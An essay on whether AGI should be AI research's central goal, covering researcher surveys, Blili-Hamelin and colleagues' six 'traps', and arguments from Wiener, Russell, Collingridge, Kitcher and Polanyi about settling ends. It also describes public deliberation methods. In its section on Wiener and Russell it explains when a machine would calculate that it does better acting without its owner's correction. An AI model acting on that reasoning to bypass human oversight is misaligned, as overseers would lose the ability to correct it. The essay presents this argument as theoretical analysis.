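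Two people independently annotated the same 40% of the papers. Their *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would agree half the time by chance, this means they agreed about 80% of the time. This is decent agreement for such a subjective task, but the annotations could still depend a good deal on each person's interpretation.

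Performance was the most common value. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), citing a 2021 version of the study, reports that it appeared in 87% of the papers. Generalisation, efficiency, interpretability and novelty were also common. Birhane and colleagues found that these highly cited papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities.

These results show what authors say in influential papers, which may differ from what they care about. Someone who has invented a faster algorithm will write that it is fast, but she may leave out her hope that it helps hospitals because reviewers don't ask for it. Later researchers see only what she wrote and learn from it which claims a successful paper has to make, so an emphasis on performance in influential papers can lead to the same emphasis in later ones.

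AAAI asked researchers about their priorities more directly in a community survey for the same report, which received 475 responses. About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half came from North America. 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose the reverse. Salvaggio cites this result to support dropping AGI as the main goal.

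The 77% is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost everyone wants an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and researchers who work on AGI could consistently choose the first option because they want their AGI to be safe. Since the two shares add up to 100%, respondents apparently had to pick one. They could also skip topics. Only slightly more than 55% answered the detailed questions about reasoning, and if about the same share answered those about AGI, the 77% is a share of roughly 260 people. The figure does show that few of them wanted AGI whatever the risk.

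University College London ran a much larger survey. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but the responses they analysed come from about 4.3% of those invited. Again, more than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so company researchers had much less weight in the results than they have in the field.

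Just over half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey didn't define AGI or cover when it would arrive. It also didn't cover whether respondents *wanted* AGI, though those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 29% of all respondents favoured this pace and about 40% were against it. Belief in inevitability can also discourage deliberation, because there seems to be little point in debating a goal that the field will reach anyway.

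A majority also thought the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities. When asked about government funding, respondents favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. One respondent complained that AI helped with intellectual tasks "while I want AI to do my laundry".

This dissatisfaction did not lead to much demand for public involvement. O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing worried people most about AI, and only about four of the 3,718 answers (0.1%) concerned a lack of public participation. An earlier report on the same survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning that they welcome public views more on how to use a technology than on what to develop.

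Both surveys predate the models of 2026. The UCL team collected its answers in June and July 2024, before the first models that reason at length, and AAAI's study ended in spring 2025. Their forecasts are therefore unreliable now, including the view of 76% of AAAI's respondents that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Preferences may have changed less. The survey by Højer and colleagues, from the following winter, found similar preferences, since few of its respondents chose creating intelligent technology as a research goal.

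### Six traps and three recommendations

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued at ICML in 2025 against treating AGI as a "north-star goal", meaning a single goal that sets the direction of a whole field. They describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing goals well, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

The *Illusion of Consensus* arises when people share a word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. Salvaggio, one of the sixteen, illustrates it with a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. Their definition of AGI narrowed from doing "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", then widened and narrowed again. They ended with systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs, a description that Salvaggio points out also fits calculators.

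*Supercharging Bad Science* describes several confusions that a vague goal encourages. For example, one group of researchers took a model's ability to link specific objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that this had much to do with human imagination. Researchers also confuse engineering with science when they treat evidence that a system works as evidence that it works for the reason they proposed. As Salvaggio puts it, a bridge that bears a load doesn't confirm the hypothesis that bridges understand gravity. Researchers also confuse exploring with confirming. Someone who tries twenty things and reports the one that worked has found a promising idea, but she has to test it on new data before she can claim to have confirmed it.

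*Presuming Value-Neutrality* means presenting a goal as purely technical when it depends on social or ethical choices. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a measure they call unbiased even though it treats harmful and helpful goals alike.

The *Goal Lottery* extends Hooker's idea from methods to goals that people adopt because of luck or incentives rather than merit. In the 1980s the AI industry put its money into expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, while deep learning was neglected for reasons that turned out to be bad. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the same pattern today in the pursuit of record benchmark scores, which bring researchers money and prestige but are often a poor guide to how a model will perform in use.

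*Generality Debt* occurs when people put off deciding what a system is for because they expect it to be able to do everything. It is similar to technical debt, which programmers take on when they use a shortcut that will create more work later. Salvaggio's example is the willingness to use more energy on AI now in the hope that we will learn from AGI how to solve the climate crisis.

The last trap is *Normalized Exclusion*. AGI is supposed to transform everybody's work, yet labour unions have had little say in it. Researchers also ignore other disciplines. For instance, they announce human-like intelligence without consulting psychologists, who have debated intelligence for generations.

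Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state scientific, engineering and social goals *specifically* enough that others can judge whether they are worthwhile. The field should be *pluralist*, pursuing many goals in many ways and dividing its computing power more evenly among them. It should also *include* more people in choosing goals, such as users, experts from other fields, data labelers, and people the results will affect.

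### Which problems would remain without AGI

Most of these traps would remain if everybody stopped talking about AGI. Blili-Hamelin himself said in his interview with Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI. The boom in expert systems, which the paper mentions under the Goal Lottery, is older than the term AGI, as is the Common Task Framework. The papers that Birhane and colleagues studied already emphasized performance in 2008, when only a small minority was interested in AGI. One of the paper's own examples of exclusion, image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas, came to light in 2015 and has nothing to do with AGI.

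The Illusion of Consensus and Generality Debt depend more on AGI, because few other goals are as vague or promise as much. But another term could replace AGI even in these cases. Son was already promising superintelligence in the same speech. OpenAI's launch posts for GPT-6 Astra did not use the term AGI but still listed benchmark scores, so a company can evidently drop the term and keep competing for records.

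Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes the traps worse, and none of this refutes them. But their evidence is thin. They give examples and citations, but don't compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't. One could do this by taking papers on the same subject from the same year, some of which mention AGI as a goal, and having people who don't know the purpose of the study rate how clearly each paper states its hypothesis. If the two groups scored equally well, AGI would be a poor explanation for bad science.

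Their argument about computing power is stronger. Current efforts to build AGI rely on enormous models, which only a few companies can afford to train. A university group could build a good reading aid for dyslexic children but has no realistic chance of building a rival to GPT-6 Astra. As long as people rank research by its contribution to AGI, they will rank most university research low, and universities will have less influence over what comes next. This effect comes from pursuing the goal, so changing the vocabulary would not remove it.

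### Whether a shared goal has helped

The field's history poses a difficulty for Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' preference for many goals. According to Koch and Peterson, AI researchers from the 1950s to the 1980s had many theories and agendas, generous funding and considerable freedom. This led to unproductive tribalism between rival camps. AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers had given up much of that freedom and let outsiders set narrow, measurable tasks, and Koch and Peterson attribute the progress largely to that change.

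Benchmarks also let unpopular ideas win acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that many colleagues looked down on deep learning until it achieved striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs that everyone understood. Wilson thinks that without such benchmarks, acceptance might have taken many more years or never come. A shared measure thus helped end the neglect of deep learning, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite as a case of the Goal Lottery. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise locking test data away so that nobody can tune a method to it. Machine learning researchers instead put theirs on the internet and competed on it for years, which worked despite that risk.

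We should be careful about drawing conclusions from one history. The early researchers lacked modern hardware and data as well as a common measure. Koch and Peterson attribute the success of deep learning more to data and computing power than to any major intellectual advance. Perhaps a field with many goals would also have flourished in the 2010s. They compare what followed to growing a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves few alternatives if it fails. The drawbacks they list are models that nobody can interpret, rising electricity use, and datasets too large to clear of social biases or to assemble without violating privacy and copyright.

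More importantly, the shared goals that worked were much more specific than AGI. ImageNet specified which photographs to label and how to count mistakes, so researchers who disagreed about other things could agree on who had won. AGI specifies neither a task nor a way to score it. The success of benchmarks therefore supports the paper's first recommendation, which is to set specific goals, but gives little support to AGI as a goal that coordinates research. It also counts somewhat against the paper's second recommendation, because the benefits came from having so many people work on the same thing. AGI may be better at coordinating investors than researchers, since a promise of almost unlimited usefulness can justify spending on a very large data centre.

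Some coordination is compatible with pluralism. A field can have fifty well-defined shared tasks, with a few hundred researchers competing on each. The difficulty is deciding how to divide the money among the tasks. A benchmark can't settle that, because a score on one task doesn't show whether another task matters more.

### Whether better definitions would be enough

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider at length the alternative view that AGI is a good north-star goal and the traps only show that we need better accounts of it. Their main example is the *Levels of AGI* framework by Morris and colleagues, which openly discusses the disagreements about goals and risks and so avoids the Illusion of Consensus. It could also make values explicit if society set standards for each level around specific risks, the way industry standards define levels of automation in cars. They admit they can't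 rule out a version of AGI that escapes the traps.

They give three reasons for rejecting AGI anyway. First, people often embrace AGI because they want one large, unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the word carries so much cultural weight that even careful researchers will add to the hype by using it, which lets interested parties attach utopian or frightening stories to AGI and demand more power and resources. Third, if the field does want one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

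The first reason is an objection to AGI only when it is the field's single goal. The researchers who adopted the term in the 2000s were a minority, so a pluralist should have wanted some of the field's money to go to them. Better definitions can also make AGI a more specific goal. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for example, drew attention to the goal of building a system that remembers last month's work, which is much more specific than "build AGI".

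The claims that Brockman and Huang made in September 2026 are evidence for the second reason, since they made headlines without a definition or a test to support them. Careful definitions had existed for years and did not prevent this, but they made the claims easier to answer. The AGI Society could compare the claims with published tests only because researchers had kept treating AGI as worth defining. If researchers gave up the concept, companies could keep using the word, and fewer people would be equipped to contradict them.

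Some defenders also answer that AGI inspires scientists to attempt ambitious things. Salvaggio replies that the climate and other crises offer plenty of ambitious problems. That is true, but a scientist excited by how minds work may not be excited by carbon accounting, and fields benefit from people who care about their subject. A more practical defence is that AGI research might produce one tool for all these problems. Whether that possibility justifies devoting most of the field's computing power to AGI depends on the chance of success and on what the same resources would achieve elsewhere. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't estimate either, and the Stargate announcement didn't include a comparison with alternatives.

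Chollet's ARC series is another attempt to improve on the usual definitions. He designed it partly to draw researchers away from simply making models larger. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubted in early 2025 that this benefit would outweigh the harm from another race for the top score. The small model that developers designed around the ARC grids and the confusion over GPT-6 Astra's two scores have since shown that their doubt was reasonable. But ARC also exposed a weakness that larger models alone had not fixed, so a specific goal can be useful even when many people pursue it for the wrong reasons.

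The paper's choice of audience is also a problem. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that the group wrote it for AI researchers, but most of the researchers in the surveys above did not have AGI as their main goal. The people who do have that goal run a few very large companies, and they don't need the agreement of researchers at an academic conference. Researchers can still usefully refuse to lend their authority to claims that nobody has tested, but this won't redirect those companies' computing power.

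The third reason would replace AGI with human benefit as the field's goal. But human benefit is a purpose that AGI could serve, so the two don't really compete, and OpenAI already claims both in its mission. "Support and benefit human beings" is at least as vague as AGI, and it would fail the paper's own requirement that goals be specific. The developer of a tutoring program and the developer of a missile defence system could both adopt it sincerely. To choose between the two projects, or to decide how much each should get, somebody has to say which benefits matter most and to whom. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would leave this to democratic deliberation in which everyone can question the goals and dissent from them, but they describe that process only in outline.

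## Whether the ends should be settled before systems are built

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to take part in choosing AI's goals. The public could do this before the systems are built or once they are in use, and researchers surveyed by University College London would rather hear from the public once they are in use. The debate over timing is much older than the term AGI, and many of the arguments concern science and technology in general.

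### A purpose that nobody can correct in time

By the end of 1959, some checkers programs could improve by studying records of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, they were clearly better than the people who had programmed them. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew a general warning from such programs in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He thought machines could be dangerous without being more intelligent than we are, just by working faster than we could follow.

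He considers a machine that acts so quickly or irrevocably that people can't usefully intervene once it has started. If they have described their purpose incompletely, the machine will pursue what they described. He concludes that before they start it, they should be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's mildest example is a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody will buy the bottles. A more serious example is a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from a war game, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

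Adding an off switch doesn't answer the argument. The factory owner could have stopped his machines any day, but he didn't know that he should. Wiener compares the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand because he can't feel the position of his limbs.

A better reply is that nobody can be as sure of a purpose as Wiener requires, because people's wishes have exceptions that they notice only when something goes wrong. Wiener saw this difficulty himself in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), excerpted in The Marginalian (2019). He wrote that promoting good is fairly easy when friends and enemies are clearly divided, but that asking a machine the right questions in advance is much harder when we can't tell who is on which side.

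In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says he thinks the field has defined success wrongly, as building machines that achieve their objectives. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in this way. Russell would instead build machines that achieve *our* objectives. Since we can't write those down completely, he would have the machines stay uncertain about them and learn from what people do.

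The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it asks first and she knows which case it is, she will allow the action only when it helps her, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A machine certain that the action was worth 10 would expect 10 either way and have no reason to ask.

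This calculation depends on the owner's judgement. If she makes the wrong call a third of the time, asking is also worth only 4. If she is less reliable than that, or can't answer in time, the machine will calculate that it does better without her, which is the situation Wiener worried about. The word "our" also needs explaining. A machine that learns what its owner wants may help a burglar steal, and people who share a machine may want incompatible things. Russell's proposal defines success in advance and leaves particular ends open, but someone must still decide whose objectives count before the machine starts learning them.

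### Tasks to keep from machines

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was disturbed that people confided in his program and that some psychiatrists began to hope for automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that we ought not to give certain tasks to computers, even if computers become able to do them. He had in mind work that calls for respect and understanding between people, such as a therapist's or a judge's.

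His argument is harder to refute if it is about who does such work rather than how well it is done. If it is a prediction that machines will do the work badly, a machine that did it well would refute him. If you pay a stranger to visit your friend in hospital, you haven't visited your friend, even if the stranger is good company. Perhaps we similarly owe a defendant a judge who knows what it is like to fear prison.

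A rule against using machines for certain tasks would harm people who would have been better off with the machine. Someone who has waited a year for a therapist may have no human alternative, and she might reasonably want to decide for herself whether to use a program. Weizenbaum's objection is meant to hold even if the program is excellent, so he can't tell her that it works badly. His argument is stronger for judges, since a defendant can't choose another court and the state punishes him in everyone's name. The argument supports excluding machines from a fairly short list of tasks, and each exclusion needs its own defence.

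### Too early to know, too late to change

Drawing up such a list requires foreseeing the problems a technology will cause, and David Collingridge doubted that we can. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote in 1980, in a passage that Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In 1908, for example, it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted how much cars would pollute the air. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later loss of control to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

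This *dilemma of control* gives a reason to settle ends early, while control is still possible, and an equally strong reason not to, since early deliberators would be deciding in ignorance. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge instead preferred *corrigible* decisions, which people can put right fairly cheaply if they prove mistaken. He recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that still perform tolerably after a mistake. A system of many small units, for instance, leaves more room for change than a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure.

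A made-up example shows why this helps. Design A costs 100 and can't be altered later, while design B costs 120 and can be. If a serious harm occurs, living with it adds 200 to the cost of A, and correcting it adds 40 to the cost of B. If the probability of harm is *p*, A costs 100 + 200*p* on average and B costs 120 + 40*p*, so B is cheaper whenever *p* is above 12.5%. The buyer doesn't need to know what the harm will be, but she needs a rough idea of how likely and how costly it is.

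*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and argues that Collingridge's dilemma is not a dilemma. The dilemma is at least incomplete, because it concerns effects, and people can discuss what they want without knowing every effect. Citizens in 1908, for example, could have discussed whether streets should belong mainly to drivers or to pedestrians, even though they could not have calculated the pollution of 1960.

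### What informed citizens would choose

The philosopher Philip Kitcher also thinks people should discuss the ends of research. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argues that scientists can pursue only a few of the endlessly many truths, and that which ones are worth pursuing depends on what people need or are curious about. If scientists and their funders choose alone, they will tend to choose what matters to them, although everyone lives with the results. Kitcher calls science *well-ordered* when its agenda matches the one that representatives of all viewpoints would choose after learning from scientists what was possible and listening to one another's needs. It must also respect moral limits on how researchers work.

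Kitcher offers an ideal with which to compare actual research, not a proposal that uninformed majorities vote on grants. But nobody can observe what an informed public would choose, so a laboratory and its critics can sincerely disagree about whether such a public would want AGI. Testing either claim requires getting real people to deliberate, and the answer may depend on whom the organisers invite and who briefs them.

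*Responsible innovation* is an approach meant to make deliberation part of ordinary research. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described four dimensions of it in 2013. Researchers should *anticipate* possible consequences without claiming to predict them, and practise *reflexivity* by examining their own purposes and assumptions. *Inclusion* brings the public and other affected people into the discussion, and *responsiveness* means being able to change direction as a result. A team building a tutoring program that ranks pupils might consider what would happen if schools used it to replace teachers, question its own assumption that faster learning is better, and consult pupils. If the pupils hated being ranked, a responsive team would remove the rankings.

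Without responsiveness, the other three dimensions would make little difference to what anyone builds. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that public engagement has stayed marginal while the key commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier. They also warn that attention can shift from which path to choose to how to follow the one that powerful interests already favour. For example, a company could consult thousands of people about how its AGI should behave without ever asking whether they want one.

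### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, calls the aim of guiding science towards social benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical" in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compares scientists to helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. Giving each helper a share of the pieces to work on alone would be useless, because few pieces in any one share would fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond as soon as someone else places a piece. If a single authority directed them, they could achieve no more together than that one person could alone.

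Scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading one another's results and choosing problems that suit their own abilities. Polanyi thinks that anyone who directs them towards another purpose disrupts this mutual adjustment. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he writes, "you cannot shape it." He also thinks that no one can know in advance which direction will prove useful. In January 1945, neither he nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity when asked on the radio. Within months the atomic bomb had released energy according to Einstein's equation.

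The bomb is an awkward example for him, though. Einstein couldn't have foreseen it, so a demand for useful results would have been a bad reason to stop his work. But the people who built it worked on a government project with a definite purpose, in the kind of laboratory Polanyi says he has "merely set aside".

Polanyi's peacetime evidence is a British attempt in 1945 to identify neglected subjects. The committee that funded universities asked the Royal Society for lists, and Polanyi, who helped compile the one for chemistry, found it vague and trivial. After a year the Society recommended seven new schools of research, apparently with negligible effect. This shows that scientists may be bad at listing gaps in their own fields and that universities can ignore advice. A single failed survey can't show an impossibility much like the ones on which physicists base their laws, but Polanyi treats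 this one as if it did.

AI's history is hard to reconcile with Polanyi's conclusion. Koch and Peterson attribute much of the field's later progress to the narrow, practical tasks that DARPA set. The helpers in Polanyi's puzzle analogy also need to see the puzzle, and companies that keep their methods confidential hide part of it. His argument therefore supports a university researcher's freedom to choose problems much more strongly than it supports OpenAI's.

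The jigsaw comparison also holds only if there is one picture to complete. This may be true of physics, where everyone studies the same universe. But AI researchers are making something, and they could make many different things. They can find out what to work on next by watching one another, but they still have to decide what they want to make.

### A maze that punishes ambition

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, give a different reason to distrust goals. They hypothesize that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". The steps that lead to an ambitious result often don't resemble it, so someone who accepts only steps that look like progress will miss them.

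They had tested the idea on a simulated robot that has to get from one point in a maze to another within a fixed time. It can sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. A small neural network steers it, and an evolutionary algorithm improves the network by trying many variants and copying the high-scoring ones with small changes. In the objective-driven runs, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In *novelty search*, it scored higher the farther it finished from the places where other robots had ended up, whether or not that was near the goal. A third version randomly chose which robots to copy.

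The mazes contained dead ends that led towards the goal. In the harder maze, a successful robot had to take a route that looked worse for a long way before it looked better. Each run on the first two maps could test up to 250,000 robots.

| Map | Solved by novelty search | Solved by objective-driven search | Solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
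| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the hard map, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than picking robots at random. The robots crowded into a dead end near the goal, and any variant that left it scored worse at first. Novelty search did not reward crowding, so its robots kept reaching new parts of the maze. Even on the medium map, novelty search needed only about a third as many attempts as rewarding closeness did. In a second experiment, two-legged robots evolved by novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for robots rewarded for distance.

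This result is striking, but it isn't a case against having ends, because Lehman and Stanley settled the end before they began. The robot had to reach a particular point, and they checked every robot against it to know when to stop. Because the goal was to reach a place, they also chose to count robots as different if they finished in different places. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. They warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

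The robots were misled by distance, a measure of progress towards the goal. The experiment is therefore evidence against a laboratory funding only ideas that raise its AGI Score, since a promising new method may well score worse at first, but it gives little reason to avoid asking what the system is for.

### Finding out by using it

Another objection is that people discover their ends by using things. Graphics chips helped revive neural networks, but the people who designed them for video games weren't trying to do that, and a committee settling the chips' purpose in advance would have chosen games. If people learn a technology's uses only by trying it, then settling its ends first means settling them when people know least.

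People discover many uses of a technology only by trying it. This is a good reason to revise ends as experience comes in, but a weaker reason to have none at the start. People who try a technology also adapt to it, so what they want afterwards is partly its effect. For example, a town that has moved its shops out to the ring road will want more parking. Those who discover these uses are its users and sellers, but the technology also affects people who are neither. A landlord may find software excellent for screening tenants, but the tenants it wrongly rejects are not its customers, so customer satisfaction won't reflect their experience.

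### The rival who does not wait

The competitive objection is that whoever stops to deliberate falls behind someone who doesn't. Wiener made an early version of this argument, although he later warned that people should be sure of a machine's purpose. In a passage from *Cybernetics* (1948), reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that he and his colleagues could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying to would only change who developed them.

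The argument holds only if deliberation takes time, the lost time matters, the rival is unwilling to deliberate too, and the rival's success would be worse than one's own. The last premise deserves suspicion because each rival can easily believe it about the other.

Whether a laboratory gains by hurrying also depends on what deliberation would have improved. Suppose two laboratories compete for a market in which a system built after deliberation is worth 14 and a hurried one 10. If both deliberate, they share the market and get 7 each. If only one hurries, it arrives first and takes all 10. If both hurry, they get 5 each. Each laboratory does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry, and each gets less than if both had deliberated.

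If the hurried system is instead worth only 6, a laboratory that expects its rival to deliberate gets 7 by deliberating and 6 by hurrying, so it has no reason to hurry. It would still hurry if it expected its rival to, because it would then get 3 by hurrying and nothing by deliberating. In this example, the objection is decisive only if the hurried system is worth more than half as much as the careful one. Otherwise, the laboratories mainly need to be able to trust each other.

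In the first case, the objection is correct as advice to a single laboratory. But both laboratories would gain if both had to wait, so the objection supports a common rule at least as much as it supports hurrying. Wiener went on to reject the "naive assumption" that the faster we put new powers to use, the better.

### Research or deployment

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the arguments are about different activities. Polanyi defends researchers' freedom to choose their problems. Wiener worries about machines in operation and Weizenbaum about handing tasks over to them, and both of these concern deployment. Someone can consistently let researchers explore whatever interests them and insist on a carefully chosen purpose before a hospital lets a system allocate its beds. The maze experiment also concerns research, since even a robot that finished in the wrong corner provided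 information useful to the search.

Kitcher and Polanyi still disagree, because both are talking about the research agenda. Which of them is more persuasive depends partly on the kind of research. Polanyi is more persuasive about theoretical physics, which costs little and has results nobody can foresee, and Kitcher about research that uses a large share of a field's computing power to build a particular kind of product.

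Leaving everything until deployment is risky for the reason Collingridge gave. A company that has spent billions on data centres, hired thousands of people and promised investors a return can no longer decide freely whether to release the system. Research and deployment can also overlap. A model that can send messages over the internet can affect strangers while researchers are still testing it, so Wiener's argument already applies during testing.

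The competitive objection is weaker against delaying deployment than against delaying research. A laboratory that postpones a release can continue its research, so it needn't lose its technical lead, although it loses income and may lose what it would have learned from users.

### One end, or limits on ends

A society can settle ends by choosing one that everybody must pursue, or by ruling some out and leaving the rest open. Polanyi argues against the first. He regards stopping whole branches of science as mutilation, but he admits that it can be done, as when the Soviet Union stopped genetics for twenty-five years. His argument therefore doesn't show that limits are impossible. Scientists could still coordinate if a few lines of research were closed, provided that those weren't the ones that connected all the others.

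In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment, novelty search, which has no steering objective, depended on limits. It rarely solved the hard map once two outer walls were gone, because the robots could then reach endless new places outside the maze. We shouldn't make too much of a comparison between walls and laws, but the experiment is compatible with limits on a search.

Weizenbaum's argument is already about limits, so it needs no change. Limits also require less agreement than a single end does. People who can't agree whether AI should mainly cure diseases or make goods cheaper may agree that no program should sentence anyone to prison. Wiener's argument requires more than limits, since the bottle factory broke no rule. But he wants us to settle the purpose of a particular machine, which needn't be the purpose of the whole field.

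Kitcher's concern also remains, because a field could respect every limit and still spend nearly all its money on advertising. To prevent that, someone has to choose among permissible ends, though they can choose a varied agenda with no single overarching goal. The competitive objection still applies too, because a company that gives up a profitable use can lose that market to one that doesn't.

### What can be undone

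How strong most of the arguments are depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Trial and error is an excellent way to work out what a tutoring program should aim for if a school can stop using the program next week. Lehman and Stanley's search needed about 35,000 attempts on average to solve the hard maze, and the failures were harmless because the robots existed only in a simulation. Neither example helps much in deciding how to set the goals of a machine that controls nuclear weapons.

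Wiener's argument, by contrast, applies only to machines whose operators can't efficiently interfere, so it gives no reason for long deliberation over a program that people can watch and correct. This makes his demand more reasonable than it first looks. A designer who can't be sure of the purpose can often slow the machine down, limit what it may do without permission, or divide its work into steps that somebody checks. Russell's machine, which is uncertain about its objective, is another way to keep correction possible, and Collingridge's preference for flexible technology applies the same idea to whole industries.

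The conflict is hardest to resolve when falling behind would also be irreversible. If the first laboratory to build a very powerful system could permanently prevent others from catching up, its rivals would risk a permanent loss by waiting, and everyone would risk a permanent loss if the winner had given its system the wrong purpose. Choosing between Wiener's argument and the competitive one would then require an estimate of both risks. If no such permanent lead is possible, a laboratory that deliberates may lose money and prestige but can recover them later, and Wiener's argument is much stronger.

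People can also easily misjudge which steps are reversible, because a series of reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change. Each driver in the twentieth century could have sold the car at any time. But once enough people had bought cars, towns spread their houses, shops and jobs far apart, and a driver who sold the car could no longer get to work. People who want to discover AI's ends through use would therefore have to watch the combined effect of the steps as well as each one, and decide in advance what would count as going too far.

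## How a public can deliberate about the ends of AI

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the public to help decide what would count as going too far with AI. Organisers can arrange this in two main ways. They can bring a small group of citizens together for several days to study a question, which gives participants time to change their minds. To reach many more people, they can invite thousands to vote online on one another's short statements.

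With either method, the question limits the answers. If a company invites people to choose rules for its chatbot, they can ask for a more polite chatbot, but they have no natural way to say they would rather have better machines for detecting cancer.

### A small group with time to think

A *mini-public* is a group of citizens, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Suppose a government wants advice on what publicly funded AI research should be for, and the organisers plan a mini-public of 100 people.

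To fill 100 places, the organisers write to 10,000 households picked at random, and 400 people volunteer. If 280 of the volunteers have a degree, a simple draw would give graduates about 70 of the places, even if only 35% of adults are graduates. So the organisers hold one draw for 35 places among the graduates and another for 65 places among the other 120 volunteers. They can balance age, sex and region in a similar way. Drawing lots stops lobby groups from filling the places and organisers from picking people who already agree with them.

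It also helps with a problem of open meetings. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and so exclude many working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers. The organisers may have to offer pay, childcare and interpreters for these people to accept a place. Even then, the quotas can't correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, the 400 volunteers may trust the government more than the people who threw the letter away do.

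Members are then briefed so that they do not vote on first impressions. They read background material and question witnesses who disagree with one another. A one-sided briefing would be worse than none, so organisers often let members call their own witnesses and have an advisory group with opposing views check the material. The choice of witnesses matters a great deal for a question about ends. If every witness builds large language models, members will learn about the risks of those models but very little about what else the money could fund.

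Members then discuss the question at small tables, each with a trained facilitator who invites quiet people to speak and stops anyone from taking over. Moving people between tables makes a group less likely to adopt an extreme position. Enríquez and colleagues think deliberation differs from merely adding up preferences because participants give one another reasons and sometimes change their minds as a result. They cite studies in which participants learned more about the issue and became more tolerant of opposing views.

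At the end, members vote on each recommendation in private, so that nobody has to disagree publicly and no facilitator can announce a consensus that doesn't exist. Organisers often require a large majority. One reason is that a 60–40 vote in a random group of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so another group might easily have split evenly. The members approve the text of a report that includes the vote counts and the minority's reasons, which makes it harder for the government to quote only the parts it likes. If the government has promised to reply publicly by a certain date, it can't simply ignore the report.

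The main drawback of citizens' assemblies is their small size. Enríquez and colleagues say they typically have 50 to 200 people, because facilitators, venues and payments are expensive. Everyone else has to trust that they would have reached similar conclusions if they had taken part.

### Voting on one another's statements

Polis is open-source software for consulting much larger numbers of people. A convener, such as a ministry or a company, describes the topic and writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and click "agree", "disagree" or "pass". According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, they can also write statements of less than 140 characters, which the software sends to other participants semi-randomly. Participants can't reply to one another, which prevents quarrels but also prevents them from asking one another for reasons.

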